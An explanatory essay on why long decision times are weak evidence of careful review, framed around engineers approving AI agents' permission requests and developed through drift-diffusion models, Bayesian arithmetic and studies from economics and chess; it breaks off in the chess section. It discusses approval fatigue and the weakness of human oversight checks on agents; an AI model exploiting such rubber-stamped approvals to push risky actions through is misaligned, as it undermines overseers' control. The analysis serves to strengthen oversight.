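# Why long decision times do not reliably indicate careful deliberation

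## Why a long decision time looks like a sign of care

Response time is the time between when a person is shown a case and when their answer is recorded, whatever they do in between. Psychologists have measured it since the nineteenth century to study mental processes they can't observe directly, and economists took it up much later. People also often use it informally in everyday life. They may take a quick yes as sure or thoughtless, and a slow one as considered or reluctant. Software now records response times in large numbers, including when people approve the actions of AI agents, which are programs that edit files, run commands and use other services on someone's behalf.

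Suppose an agent tidying a company's server asks whether it may delete a folder, and an engineer approves after 3 seconds. A second engineer gets a similar request and approves after 40 seconds. A manager who reads the log will probably conclude that the second engineer checked the request and the first didn't. That may be right, but it's also possible that the first engineer had created the folder an hour earlier and knew exactly what was in it, while the second spent 35 of the 40 seconds on an email.

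The manager has good reason to want some sign of care, because the answers carry little information. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite a figure that users of one coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. They also asked 107 software practitioners how they handle such requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some overlap between the groups. A third said they had become less careful over time. Careful and careless approvals are therefore both common, and in a log they look the same except for the decision time.

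*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major agent platforms converging on a design in which the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. It also reports that two of the companies involved name approval fatigue, the habit of confirming without looking, as a core weakness. Some proposals since then would use the delay as evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), for example, lists approval latency among the things that could show that a human approval is real.

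### What the log measures and what the manager wants to know

Time-to-approve is the response time that a software log records for an approval. In Claude Code, for example, an organisation that switches on tracing gets an entry for how long each action waits for a permission decision, separate from the time the action then takes to run, according to documentation from its developer, Anthropic. The entry gives the total wait without dividing it into time spent reading, thinking and away from the desk.

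The manager wants to know about scrutiny, which is how much relevant evidence a reviewer examines and uses before deciding, relative to what the case requires. That requirement varies. A request to list the files in a folder may need only one glance, in which case a reviewer who glances at it has scrutinised it fully. A request to change the access rules of a production database may need ten minutes and a second window.

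Scrutiny is different from both accuracy and effort. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time. A diligent reviewer can still be wrong, for instance when the prompt leaves out an important fact. A tired reviewer can work hard to understand a command without checking which folder it applies to, while an expert finds the problem at once. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described staying active in an exchange with an AI without necessarily reasoning about its content. The study concludes that the amount of interaction is not, by itself, evidence of effective oversight.

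Observers nevertheless readily infer effort from time, and quality from effort. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) tested this in seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first, participants imagined being admissions officers consulting a colleague's forecast of a student's success. They were told only how quickly the colleague had answered (for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause"), not what the forecast was, and they rated slower forecasts as more accurate. A second study, about sales forecasts, gave the same result, though both effects were small (0.25 and 0.15 on a standardised scale). When the forecaster was an algorithm, the effect reversed. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they thought forecasting was hard for people and easy for algorithms, so they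 saw effort as a good sign only in people.

People also take a long decision time as a sign of doubt, as Van de Calseyde, Keren and Zeelenberg (2014) found in *Decision time as information in judgment and choice*. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, participants inferred a stronger liking for the chosen item when the chooser had decided faster. By that logic, the reviewer who took 40 seconds to approve the request nearly refused it. A reviewer may hesitate because of something they found while examining the request, but may equally hesitate because the request made no sense, and then approve it anyway.

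### Fast and slow thinking

The inference from long decision times to care gets much of its credibility from dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slower, deliberate thinking. Many readers know these as System 1 and System 2, from the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In one common version, intuition supplies a default answer, which deliberation may or may not correct. Experiments with invalid but plausible arguments illustrate the idea. When told that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, 71% of participants accepted the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is true but does not follow. Under time pressure, people rely more on believability and reason less accurately, as one would expect if checking the logic takes time. The same terms now appear in writing on AI oversight. *AI Agents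 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites early evidence that people engage with coding agents mainly through System 1.

The theory's defenders make a much weaker claim about speed than the popular version does. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define deliberate thinking by its heavy use of working memory and its capacity to entertain hypothetical situations. They treat speed as only a typical correlate, along with a dozen or so other features that often but not always occur together. They reject as fallacies the ideas that fast processing must be intuitive and that deliberation always gets the right answer. They write that deliberate reasoning can be slow and careful or "quick and casual". So even someone who accepts dual-process theory cannot infer the type of thinking from how long it took, and a reviewer who is deliberating may still be doing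 it badly.

In *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, the economist Rubinstein (2007) proposed that choices made on instinct take less time than choices that need reasoning. Several thousand students and members of lecture audiences answered small decision problems on a website, which recorded the time between the server receiving a request for a problem and receiving the answer. The first example was a game with two moves. The top move pays 2 if the opponent goes left and nothing otherwise, and the bottom move pays 1 if the opponent goes right and nothing otherwise. The opponent loses whatever the player wins. The top move is attractive because of its larger prize, while seeing the case for the bottom move requires thinking about what the opponent will want to avoid. Of 2,029 students, 63% chose top, with a median time of 37 seconds. Those who chose bottom had a median time of 50 seconds.

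The gap was wider in a second, larger game. Players who chose the one move that survives a step-by-step elimination of bad strategies took a median of 161 seconds, compared with 76 and 83 seconds for those who chose the two popular alternatives.

In the examples so far, Rubinstein first decided which choice was instinctive (by intuition, as the paper acknowledges) and then found that it was faster. In later examples the classification was less obvious, so Rubinstein inferred it from the times, calling this "reverse engineering". One was the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $100 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The instinctive offer could be an even split or nearly everything for oneself. Offers below $50 took about a quarter longer than even splits, and Rubinstein took this to support the view that the even split is instinctive for many people.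 Among players offered only $10, those who accepted and those who refused took almost the same time. Rubinstein concluded that this cast doubt on a brain-imaging study that had linked acceptance to reasoning and refusal to emotion. But two different processes can take equally long, so the matching times are weak grounds for that doubt.

The paper contains good evidence against interpreting decision times too simply. In a game where theory recommends claiming the lowest permitted amount, the people who did so had middling times. Rubinstein's explanation is that some of them worked the answer out and others remembered it from a course, so the median combines two quite different ways of reaching the same answer. An experienced reviewer who recognises a safe command is much like the student who remembered. Elsewhere Rubinstein explains a fast choice as "reasonless", close to a random pick, rather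 than instinctive, so a short time alone does not show whether someone used intuition or picked almost at random.

Rubinstein also warns that the data are very noisy, since servers differ in speed and people differ in how fast they read and think, and advises against this kind of research with fewer than several thousand people. With thousands of answers, a difference of 13 seconds between two medians is reliable. It is not much use for judging one person, or the manager's two, because an answer after 45 seconds in the first game could easily have come from either group.

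The approach still spread. Rubinstein's later paper, *Response time and decision making*, explicitly adopts Kahneman's fast-and-slow view and treats response time as an indicator of the type of reasoning. In *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) reviewed the field and found that economists most often interpreted response times through two-system models. Many studies of generosity and fairness simply classed the faster choices as intuitive, which Spiliopoulos and Ortmann thought "may be a problematic identification strategy".

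### Reasoning backwards from slowness

Treating slowness as a sign of reflection is an example of reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from an observed sign. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an automatic process will finish sooner than a deliberate one. The second is that a choice can be classified as automatic because it was made sooner. Even if the first claim is true, the second can be false, because other things also affect decision time, above all how hard the choice is.

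Inferring careful thought from a slow answer is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Careful thought takes time, but a slow answer would prove careful thought only if nothing else took time. In *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on an article of the same name, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) add that intuition can be slow and deliberation fast, within limits. They argue that a few seconds may be enough for conscious reflection and that thirty are ample. In the article they criticise, the supposedly intuitive decisions took 38.4 seconds on average and the others 48.5, so people in both groups had plenty of time to think. They do cite Rubinstein's 2007 paper as an insightful use of response times, so they do not dismiss the measure altogether.

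An invalid deduction can still be decent evidence, and the manager doesn't need proof. The useful question is how far a slow answer should move the manager's opinion, and that depends on two probabilities: how often careful reviewers are slow, and how often careless ones are. Take a hard case, and suppose that a careful reviewer is slow on it with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.7. Suppose also that the manager starts out thinking it equally likely that the reviewer was careful or careless. Bayes' theorem then gives

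P(careful | slow) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56.

Suppose 90 of 100 careful reviewers are slow, and so are 70 of 100 careless ones. Of the 160 slow reviewers, 90 are careful, so a slow answer raises the manager's belief that a reviewer was careful from 50% to only about 56%, which is hardly worth acting on.

The result depends mostly on the 0.7, the probability that a careless reviewer is slow. Even if careful reviewers were always slow, a slow answer would raise the belief that the reviewer was careful to only 59%. If careful reviewers are slow nine times in ten, a slow answer justifies 90% confidence only if careless ones are slow no more than one time in ten. Treating long times as evidence of care therefore requires knowing how often *careless* reviewers are slow, which a log of ordinary approvals does not show.

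Under the same assumptions, the manager learns more from a fast answer than from a slow one. Only 10 of the careful reviewers are fast, against 30 of the careless ones, so a quick approval of a hard case lowers the manager's belief that the reviewer was careful from 50% to 25%. This inference works only because the case is hard. Careful reviewers are also fast on easy cases, so a manager who doesn't know which cases were hard can't tell whether 3 seconds was too short.

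Even with hundreds of approvals to go on, a manager probably learns little more from a reviewer's repeated delays than from the first, because the delays are likely to share a cause. If each delay were independent evidence, ten slow answers in a row on hard cases would raise the manager's belief that the reviewer is careful to about 92%. But a reviewer who habitually leaves the prompt open while doing other work will be slow for that reason all ten times, so the tenth delay adds almost nothing to the first.

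Careless reviewers are often slow because any of four things can lengthen a response time. The evidence in the case may be weak or conflicting, so that even a superficial look does not settle it quickly. The person may be cautious and demand a lot of evidence before answering. They may have expected the opposite answer and need more evidence to change their mind. And some of the time may be spent on something other than the decision, such as reading, moving the mouse or looking at another window. The drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence moving between two thresholds, has a separate parameter for each of these.

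## How the drift-diffusion model produces a choice and a response time

The drift-diffusion model works roughly like a counter. Suppose an engineer has to approve or reject an agent's request, and the counter starts at 10. Each piece of information the engineer takes in moves it one step up or down. At 20 the engineer approves, and at 0 the engineer rejects. If the request is safe and fairly clear, perhaps 60% of the steps go up, and the counter will reach 20 before 0 about 98% of the time, after 48 steps on average. If the request is less clear and only 55% of the steps go up, an equally careful engineer will approve 88% of the time and take 76 steps on average.

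Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, use random walks like these to illustrate the model. In the model itself, the steps are so small and frequent that the evidence total, x, moves continuously. Its change over a very short time dt is

dx = v dt + s dW.

Here v is the drift rate, the average speed at which the total moves towards one answer. The second term is noise, where dW is a random amount with mean zero and variance dt, and s sets the size of the noise. Researchers usually fix s at 1 so that they can read v as a ratio of signal to noise, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains. Fixing s does not restrict the model, because doubling s and every other quantity on the evidence scale would leave the predictions unchanged.

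The total begins at the starting point z, which lies between a threshold at 0 and another at a. As soon as it touches either one, the person settles on the corresponding answer, say "approve" at a and "reject" at 0. The time this takes is the decision time. A recorded answer also includes time for seeing the case and pressing the button, so

response time = decision time + non-decision time.

The same noisy running total of evidence therefore determines both the answer and the response time. Because the noise varies, the same person in the same frame of mind can give different answers to two identical requests and take different amounts of time.

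### Where the model comes from

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced the model in 1978, in *A theory of memory retrieval*. It was originally meant to explain a task in which people memorise a list and then judge whether a test item was on it, according to *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* (Boag, Stevenson and colleagues, 2021). The drift rate represented how well the item matched memory.

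The idea of collecting evidence until there is enough predates the drift-diffusion model. The statistician Abraham Wald proved that, for a choice between two known alternatives, a procedure of this kind needs the fewest observations on average to reach a given accuracy. Psychologists built random-walk models of choice on that result in the 1960s. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) point out in *Diffusion Decision Model* that the proof no longer applies when easy and hard cases are mixed and the person can't tell in advance which is coming. Reviewers of agent requests are usually in that position, so their thresholds may not be optimal.

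Researchers have since fitted the model to judgements of brightness, number and motion, to recognition memory, and to deciding whether a string of letters is a word. They have also used it to study sleep deprivation, alcohol, dyslexia and swarms of bees. The model also works for tasks done on paper. Dirk, Kratzsch and colleagues (2017), in *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time*, gave 40 people a word-judging task and timed each tick with a digital pen.

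The drift-diffusion model has to match the proportion of correct answers and the full distribution of response times, for right and wrong answers separately. This is a stronger test than matching average times, which many models can do. Human response times typically cluster near the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. The model produces this shape without any extra assumption, because noise can delay an answer almost indefinitely but can speed it up only by a limited amount.

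### What each parameter stands for

The drift rate represents the quality of the evidence a person gets from a case, so it should change with difficulty. Ratcliff and McKoon tested this with 15 students who watched a cloud of dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. Between 5% and 50% of the dots moved together, and the rest moved at random. Accuracy rose from 58% on the hardest displays to 94% on the easiest, and the average response time fell from about 660 to 550 milliseconds. The model fitted the results at all six levels of difficulty with only the drift rate changing between them. The drift rate also depends on the observer, since an expert gets better evidence from the same display than a novice does.

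Threshold separation, the distance a between the thresholds, represents caution, so an instruction to be fast or accurate should change it. In a second experiment with the dots, asking for accuracy instead of speed lengthened the median response time by 120 to 200 milliseconds. The fitted separation grew by about 40%, and the data could be fitted without changing the drift rates.

The starting point represents what the person expects before looking. Ratcliff and McKoon moved it by telling participants that 75% of the displays in a block would go one way. It shifted from the midpoint between the thresholds to roughly a third of the way from the likelier answer's threshold to the other. The likelier answer then needed less evidence and came sooner, while the other needed more evidence.

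Non-decision time should grow when the case takes longer to perceive or the answer takes longer to enter. Unlike the other parameters, it adds to every response time and does not affect accuracy. Boag and colleagues mention that in complicated tasks it can also include processes such as visual search and switching between tasks.

These manipulations sometimes change more than one parameter. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Voss, Rothermund and Voss asked people to judge the main colour of a square of green and orange pixels. The experimenters varied the difficulty, the required caution, the share of each colour and the ease of the hand movement. Every change affected the intended parameter, but the demand for caution also lengthened the estimated non-decision time. Either the model wrongly counted some decision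 time as non-decision time, or people told to be careful really do look and press more slowly.

None of the model's four parameters measures how carefully a reviewer examined the relevant evidence. A reviewer with a small threshold separation needs little evidence to decide, but one who needs a lot may still get it from the wrong source. If an agent describes its command as a routine clean-up and the reviewer reads only that description, the accumulated evidence may climb quickly towards approval whatever the command does. The drift rate is then high, although the reviewer has examined almost nothing relevant. In the dots experiment, the researchers could check whether people used good evidence because they knew the right answer, which a log of approvals rarely contains.

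### Two equations for accuracy and time

When the starting point is midway between the thresholds (z = a/2), two short formulas give the accuracy and the average decision time:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(va/2s²).

*Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) uses the first with s set to 1. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) gives the second in different notation.

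The first formula is easier to understand as odds. The odds of a correct answer are exp(va/s²) to 1, so if the noise is fixed, they depend only on the product of drift rate and threshold separation. A person can therefore compensate for weak evidence by accumulating more of it before choosing.

The formula for the average decision time follows from the formula for P. The total moves towards the correct answer at an average speed of v, so the average decision time is the average net distance it moves divided by v. The total starts at a/2 and finishes at a with probability P and at 0 otherwise, so its average finishing position is aP. The average net distance is therefore a(P − ½), and the average time is (a/v)(P − ½). Substituting the formula for P gives the expression with tanh, a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

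For a very clear case, tanh is close to 1 and the average time is about a/2v, the distance to the correct threshold divided by the speed. As v approaches zero, the average time approaches a²/4s² instead of growing without limit, because noise alone eventually carries the total to one of the thresholds. When v is zero, the person is right half the time.

That limit matters for approvals because it means guessing can be slow. Bian and colleagues rely on it in a study of people with depression and healthy volunteers, who judged whether a cartoon face had a short or a long mouth. In their model, participants switch between an engaged state and a lapsed state, in which the drift rate is zero and the starting point is midway between the two boundaries. A lapsed participant still takes time to answer, but the face does not influence the answer.

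*Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* notes that Ratcliff usually sets s to 0.1 instead of 1. On that scale, the fitted separation in the dots experiment was 0.111, the drift rate ranged from 0.042 on the hardest displays to 0.369 on the easiest, and non-decision time averaged 0.418 seconds. With these values, the formulas predict 61% correct in 0.72 seconds on the hardest displays and 98% in 0.56 seconds on the easiest. The students got 58% correct in about 0.66 seconds and 94% in about 0.55. The formulas come fairly close even though they assume that drift rate, starting point and non-decision time stay the same from trial to trial. The full model lets all three vary somewhat, which is also how it explains errors that are slower than correct answers.

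On the easiest displays, non-decision time made up about three quarters of the predicted response time. Even in a simple laboratory task with one key for each answer, most of the time in a fast response can be spent on something other than deciding.

If the starting point is not in the middle, the probability of finishing at the upper threshold is

P(upper) = (1 − exp(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2va/s²)),

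and the average decision time is (aP − z)/v, by the same reasoning as before. Take s = 1, a = 4 and a safe but unclear request with v = 0.25. A reviewer who starts in the middle approves it 73% of the time, after 3.70 time units on average. A reviewer who expects requests to be safe, and starts at 3, approves it 90% of the time after 2.38. The second reviewer is faster and more often right here, but only because the request was in fact safe.

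### A careful and a hasty reviewer

Two hypothetical reviewers are equally able, so each case gives both the same drift rate. Both start midway between the two thresholds. They differ only in how much evidence they require. The careful reviewer has a threshold separation of 4, and the hasty one has 2.5. The table gives average decision times in arbitrary units, with s = 1, and the share of correct answers.

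| | Easy case (v = 2) | Hard case (v = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful reviewer (a = 4) | 1.00 (over 99.9% correct) | 3.70 (73% correct) |
| Hasty reviewer (a = 2.5) | 0.62 (99% correct) | 1.51 (65% correct) |

The hasty reviewer takes about 50% longer on a hard case (1.51) than the careful reviewer takes on an easy one (1.00). A manager who saw only these two times would conclude that the hasty reviewer was the careful one. This mistake is likely whenever cases vary a lot in difficulty. In this example, the careful reviewer takes 3.7 times as long on the hard case as on the easy one, but only 1.6 times as long as the hasty reviewer on the easy case and 2.4 times as long on the hard one.

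Which of those two times is longer depends on the numbers chosen. With a threshold separation of 2, the hasty reviewer would average 0.98 on the hard case, nearly the same as the careful reviewer's 1.00 on the easy one. Yet the hasty reviewer would be right 62% of the time and the careful reviewer almost always.

In either column, the careful reviewer is slower. A manager can therefore learn something about caution from decision times, provided that the people compared are equally able, start from the same expectation, and decide the same case or equally hard ones. Even then, the time taken on a single answer is weak evidence. In the model, the careful reviewer's decision times on the hard case average 3.70 with a standard deviation of 3.0, and the hasty reviewer's average 1.51 with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the careful reviewer will often be the quicker of the two.

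The table leaves out non-decision time. If the hasty reviewer spent 3 time units on an email while handling the easy case, the logged time would be 3.62, about as long as the careful reviewer needs for the hard case.

The careful reviewer is only 73% accurate on the hard case, despite taking nearly four times as long over it as over the easy one, because the extra time doesn't make up for the much weaker evidence. Over a time t the signal grows as vt and the noise as s√t, so evidence that is eight times weaker needs 64 times as long to stand out equally well from the noise. To be as accurate on the hard case as on the easy one, the careful reviewer would need a threshold separation of 32 and would take 64 time units on average. Someone who keeps the same standard of evidence for every case will therefore slow down on hard ones and still get many more of them wrong.

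### Related models

Several other models also have evidence accumulating to a threshold but differ in how it accumulates. In the linear ballistic accumulator, which Brown and Heathcote (2008) proposed in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, each answer has its own total. The totals rise in straight lines, without noise during the decision, and the first to reach the threshold determines the choice. The only randomness is variation from one decision to the next. The leaky competing accumulator, which Usher and McClelland published in 2001, also has a total for each answer, but the totals are noisy and lose some of their evidence over time, and each one pushes the others down.

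Separate totals are useful for modeling approvals because they extend easily to more than two answers, and many reviewers can ask for changes as well as approve or reject. Ratcliff and colleagues note that the standard drift-diffusion model has no simple extension of this kind.

The differences between these models often matter little for choices between two answers. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues analysed six such models in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* and showed that all but one can be reduced to the drift-diffusion model. In all of the models above, people take longer when the evidence is weaker or when they demand more of it, so the models can explain a slow answer without a separate, more reflective kind of thinking.

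In another variant, the thresholds fall over time, so a person needs less evidence to decide the longer they have taken. Long times would then be even less reassuring, because the slowest approvals would rest on the least evidence. Ratcliff and colleagues report a comparison across hundreds of participants in ten studies, where fixed thresholds described the great majority of people better. Most of the support for falling thresholds came from experiments with monkeys, or from procedures designed for them. But some came from tasks with very long decision times, so the case for fixed thresholds is weakest for the decisions most like a long review.

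### Decisions that take minutes

Most tests of the model use decisions that take a second or two. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using it only for single-stage decisions with average response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, suggest that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts to decide.

People often review an agent's request in several stages. A reviewer may read the prompt, open another window to check what a folder contains, and come back. The standard model has one drift rate for the whole decision, but this reviewer's evidence arrives in bursts with gaps between them. The reviewer also chooses what to look at next, which the model's equations don't describe.

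Some evidence suggests that the limit of 1.5 seconds is too strict. When psychologists varied the difficulty, instructions, hand movement and payoffs in a figure-judging task that took several seconds per answer, the parameters responded much as they do in fast tasks. *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* applies a version of the model to questions from ability tests and a mock exam, though applying the model does not test whether its parameters measure what they are supposed to.

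Researchers have also used related models for more than 25 years to study choices between gambles and between consumer products. In one of these, decision field theory, a person's attention moves from one attribute to another, and a preference builds up from the advantages and disadvantages they notice. A later model of food choices uses eye-tracking to measure which option a person is looking at and varies the drift rate accordingly. Ratcliff and colleagues describe its fit to choices, response times and eye movements as impressive. This later model may be a better guide to reviewing than the standard one, because a reviewer who never looks at the dangerous line of a command gets no evidence from it, however long the prompt stays open.

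Perhaps the closest laboratory parallel is the expanded judgement task, where participants see a series of items, such as coloured patches or line segments, and combine them into one decision. The standard model does less well here. Some studies found that later items counted for more than earlier ones, and others found the opposite. Few researchers have examined the full spread of decision times in these tasks. Where they did, the times varied much more than a simple random walk predicts, and a model in which people ignore small pieces of evidence fitted better. Ratcliff and colleagues suspect that limited working memory plays a part, since people have to remember earlier items while taking in new ones. A reviewer reading a long list of file changes should face the same difficulty.

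For reviews that last minutes, then, the numbers in the table are an illustration, not a forecast. But the pattern in the table depends on far fewer assumptions than the full model makes. If people stop once they have enough evidence, and evidence accumulates more slowly in hard cases, a reviewer who requires little evidence can spend longer on a hard case than a reviewer who requires a lot spends on an easy one.

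## Evidence strength: why close cases take longer and slow answers are often worse

How hard a case is, and therefore its drift rate, depends on the reviewer as well as the case. A command that changes file permissions may be obvious to an engineer who writes such commands weekly and nearly unreadable to one who has never seen the syntax. Suppose the first engineer's drift rate for this command is 2, the second's is 0.25, and both are equally cautious, with a threshold separation of 4. The second will take 3.7 times as long on average and be wrong far more often, yet a manager who saw only the times could easily mistake the second engineer for the more careful one.

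Experimenters can separate the effect of the person from the effect of the case if they control the strength of the evidence. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, gave four people the moving-dots task. In their model, the drift rate is the share of dots moving together multiplied by the participant's sensitivity to motion. In the first phase, the fitted sensitivities ranged from 14.9 to 20.9, so the least sensitive participant needed about 40% more coherent motion than the most sensitive one to reach the same drift rate. By the last phase, sensitivity had risen by 20% to 35% in three participants and had not changed in the fourth. Practice may explain the rise, but the experiment did not test that.

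A long response time can therefore mean a hard case or a weak reviewer. A hard case may need a second opinion, while a weak reviewer may need training or different cases. A manager can't tell from one response time which it was. If several people reviewed the same request and were all slow, the request was probably hard.

### Weak signals and small differences in value

Evidence strength can have a large effect on decision time in the dots task. In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, people took about 490 milliseconds to answer correctly when all the dots moved together, and about 920 milliseconds when all of them moved at random. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to chance. People spent the most time on the random displays, where they could only guess because there was no overall direction to detect.

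People also took longer when they had four possible answers instead of two, and the increase was similar regardless of how strong the motion was. For the same reason, a reviewer who can approve, reject or ask for changes may be slower than one who can only approve or reject, without being any more careful.

When people choose between things they want, there is often no correct answer for an experimenter to check. The difficulty of the choice depends on how far apart the options are in value to the person choosing. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) asked people to make 27 choices between rewards available at different dates. They predicted that people would decide faster when one option was worth much more to them than the other, and their model explained 54% of the variance in average decision time. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report that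 Chabris and colleagues also estimated people's impatience from response times alone, and that these estimates were almost as predictive as those based on the choices themselves.

Researchers can therefore use decision times to infer how close the options were for a particular person. But a request can seem like a close call to a reviewer whether they examined it thoroughly or barely looked at it.

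People tend to spend too long choosing between options that are nearly equal in value. Picking the worse one makes little difference, so they would use their time better by quickly picking either. In experiments published in 2016, participants spent too long on such problems and did not shift their time towards problems where the best option was worth much more than the alternative. They used their time better when the experimenters cut them off once a decision had taken too long.

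Unlike these choices, an approval request can be a close call and still have a lot at stake, for instance if its description is vague and the command might wipe a database. A reviewer shouldn't just pick an answer arbitrarily in that case. But rereading the description for another minute is unlikely to help much, because the evidence in it is weak. It's better to spend that minute opening the folder to see what the command would delete, since this raises the drift rate.

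### Why wrong answers tend to be slow

In the basic drift-diffusion model, wrong answers take as long on average as correct ones, and the full distribution of times is the same, provided that the drift rate and thresholds are fixed and the starting point is midway between the thresholds. Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*, point out that this is true even when the evidence is so strong that errors are very rare.

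This is because every path that the evidence total can take to the wrong threshold has a mirror image that reaches the correct threshold at the same moment. The drift makes the mirror image more likely by a factor of exp(va/s²), however long the path is, so fast and slow answers are equally likely to be right. If a reviewer could decide the same request afresh hundreds of times, with the same caution and the same quality of evidence, the decision times would not help identify which answers were wrong.

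Real reviewers decide requests of varying difficulty. Suppose the careful reviewer, with a threshold separation of 4, handles 100 easy cases (v = 2) and 100 hard ones (v = 0.25). The reviewer gets practically all of the easy cases right, taking 1.00 time units on average. Of the hard cases, the reviewer gets 73 right and 27 wrong, and the average time is 3.70 for right and wrong answers alike. The correct answers average 2.14 because they combine 100 quick ones with 73 slow ones. The errors average 3.69 because nearly all of them come from hard cases.

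The reviewer is equally cautious throughout, yet the errors take about 70% longer than the correct answers. A manager who picked out the slowest approvals as the most trustworthy would be selecting hard cases, and with them most of the mistakes.

Slow errors also occur when the cases are equally hard. Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019), in *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy Differs Between Humans and Rats*, gave people and rats the same dots task, with the same equipment and analysis. Among displays of equal strength, people were less accurate when they took longer, whereas rats were more accurate, and the effect was about as large. Gradual changes over the session, such as improvement with practice, could create a false pattern like this. Shevinsky and Reinagel therefore also compared each error only with a correct answer from shortly before it, and the difference between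 the species remained.

One explanation is that the drift rate varies even when the display doesn't, perhaps because attention wanders. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* (van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove, 2016) explains that moments of high drift then produce fast correct answers and moments of low drift produce slow errors, much as a mixture of easy and hard cases does. Variation in the starting point instead makes errors fast, since most of them happen when the total begins close to the wrong threshold. Nguyen and Reinagel simulated both and found that variation in drift rate could reproduce the human pattern and variation in starting point could reproduce the rats'. They caution that this doesn't prove either kind of variation is the cause.

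Kira and colleagues also found that faster answers were more accurate at equal difficulty, but they favour a different explanation. When they estimated each participant's thresholds from the data, without assuming a shape, the thresholds fell as a decision went on. This conflicts with the comparison across ten studies, in which fixed thresholds described most people better. Kira's four participants had trained extensively and were trying to earn as many points per minute as possible, which would encourage anyone to stop working on a difficult display.

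### Why quick answers should often be better

Fast answers can be better than slow ones without any flaw in how people decide. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) prove that we should expect this pattern from someone who uses time as well as possible but doesn't know in advance how hard the case is.

The usual reason for thinking that slow answers are better is that a person who waits longer has more information. If someone else set the stopping time at random, later answers would be more accurate. But people choose when to stop, and they stop early when the evidence so far happens to be strong. In a single problem with fixed thresholds, this tendency exactly cancels the benefit of the extra information, which is why accuracy doesn't change with time in the basic model. When problems differ in difficulty, strong early evidence is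 also more likely to come from an easy problem. Together, these two effects outweigh the benefit of the extra information, so accuracy falls with decision time on average.

The person's thresholds should also shrink as time passes. Suppose they have compared two options for a long time and their evidence total is still close to where it began. If they were certain that one option was better by a known amount, they would treat the evidence so far as noise and carry on as though they had just started, so their thresholds would stay constant. If they didn't know how far apart the options were, they would conclude that the two are probably about equally good and that more thought isn't worth the time. They would then settle for weaker evidence than they required at the start, which makes a late answer less reliable.

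Permission requests don't quite fit this argument, since a reviewer can't conclude from a lack of clear evidence that it hardly matters whether the agent deletes the database. A closer match is a decision-maker who knows the stakes but not how informative the evidence will be. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier work on that problem, in which the best thresholds also shrink towards zero, but more slowly. They shrink because someone who has learned little so far can expect to learn little more. A reviewer who approves an unclear request after several minutes may have met their original standard or lowered it.

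Researchers still disagree about how much people's thresholds fall, but the main result doesn't depend on the answer. In the example above, the careful reviewer never lowered the threshold separation, and the errors were still much slower than the correct answers.

The result also requires that the person's expectations about difficulty be correct and that the decisions be of one kind. People would reasonably spend longer choosing a house than choosing lunch, so we would learn little from pooling the two about whether slow choices are worse. The people compared must also not differ too much in how burdensome they find spending time on a decision, as reviewers with different workloads may well do.

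### Grandmasters at the board

Professional chess is closer than a laboratory task with dots to a review that takes minutes and requires expertise. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at grandmaster level. Each player had at least two hours for a game and decided how to divide that time among their moves. A chess program far stronger than any human supplied the best move in each position. Sunde and colleagues left out each player's first fifteen moves, which players often know by heart.

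Players spent an average of 2.7 minutes on a move and chose the move the program rated best 56.5% of the time. When Sunde and colleagues compared moves by the same player in the same game, they found that the chance of playing the best move was 2.3 percentage points lower for each extra minute spent.

Difficulty partly explains why slower moves were worse. Players took longer when the program had to search more possibilities and when the best move was only slightly better than the next best. Sunde and colleagues estimate that players spent about 34 seconds less on a move when the best option was better by the value of one pawn than when the top two were equal. After they adjusted for both measures of difficulty and the time left on the player's clock, each extra minute was still associated with a chance of playing the best move that was 1.6 percentage points lower.

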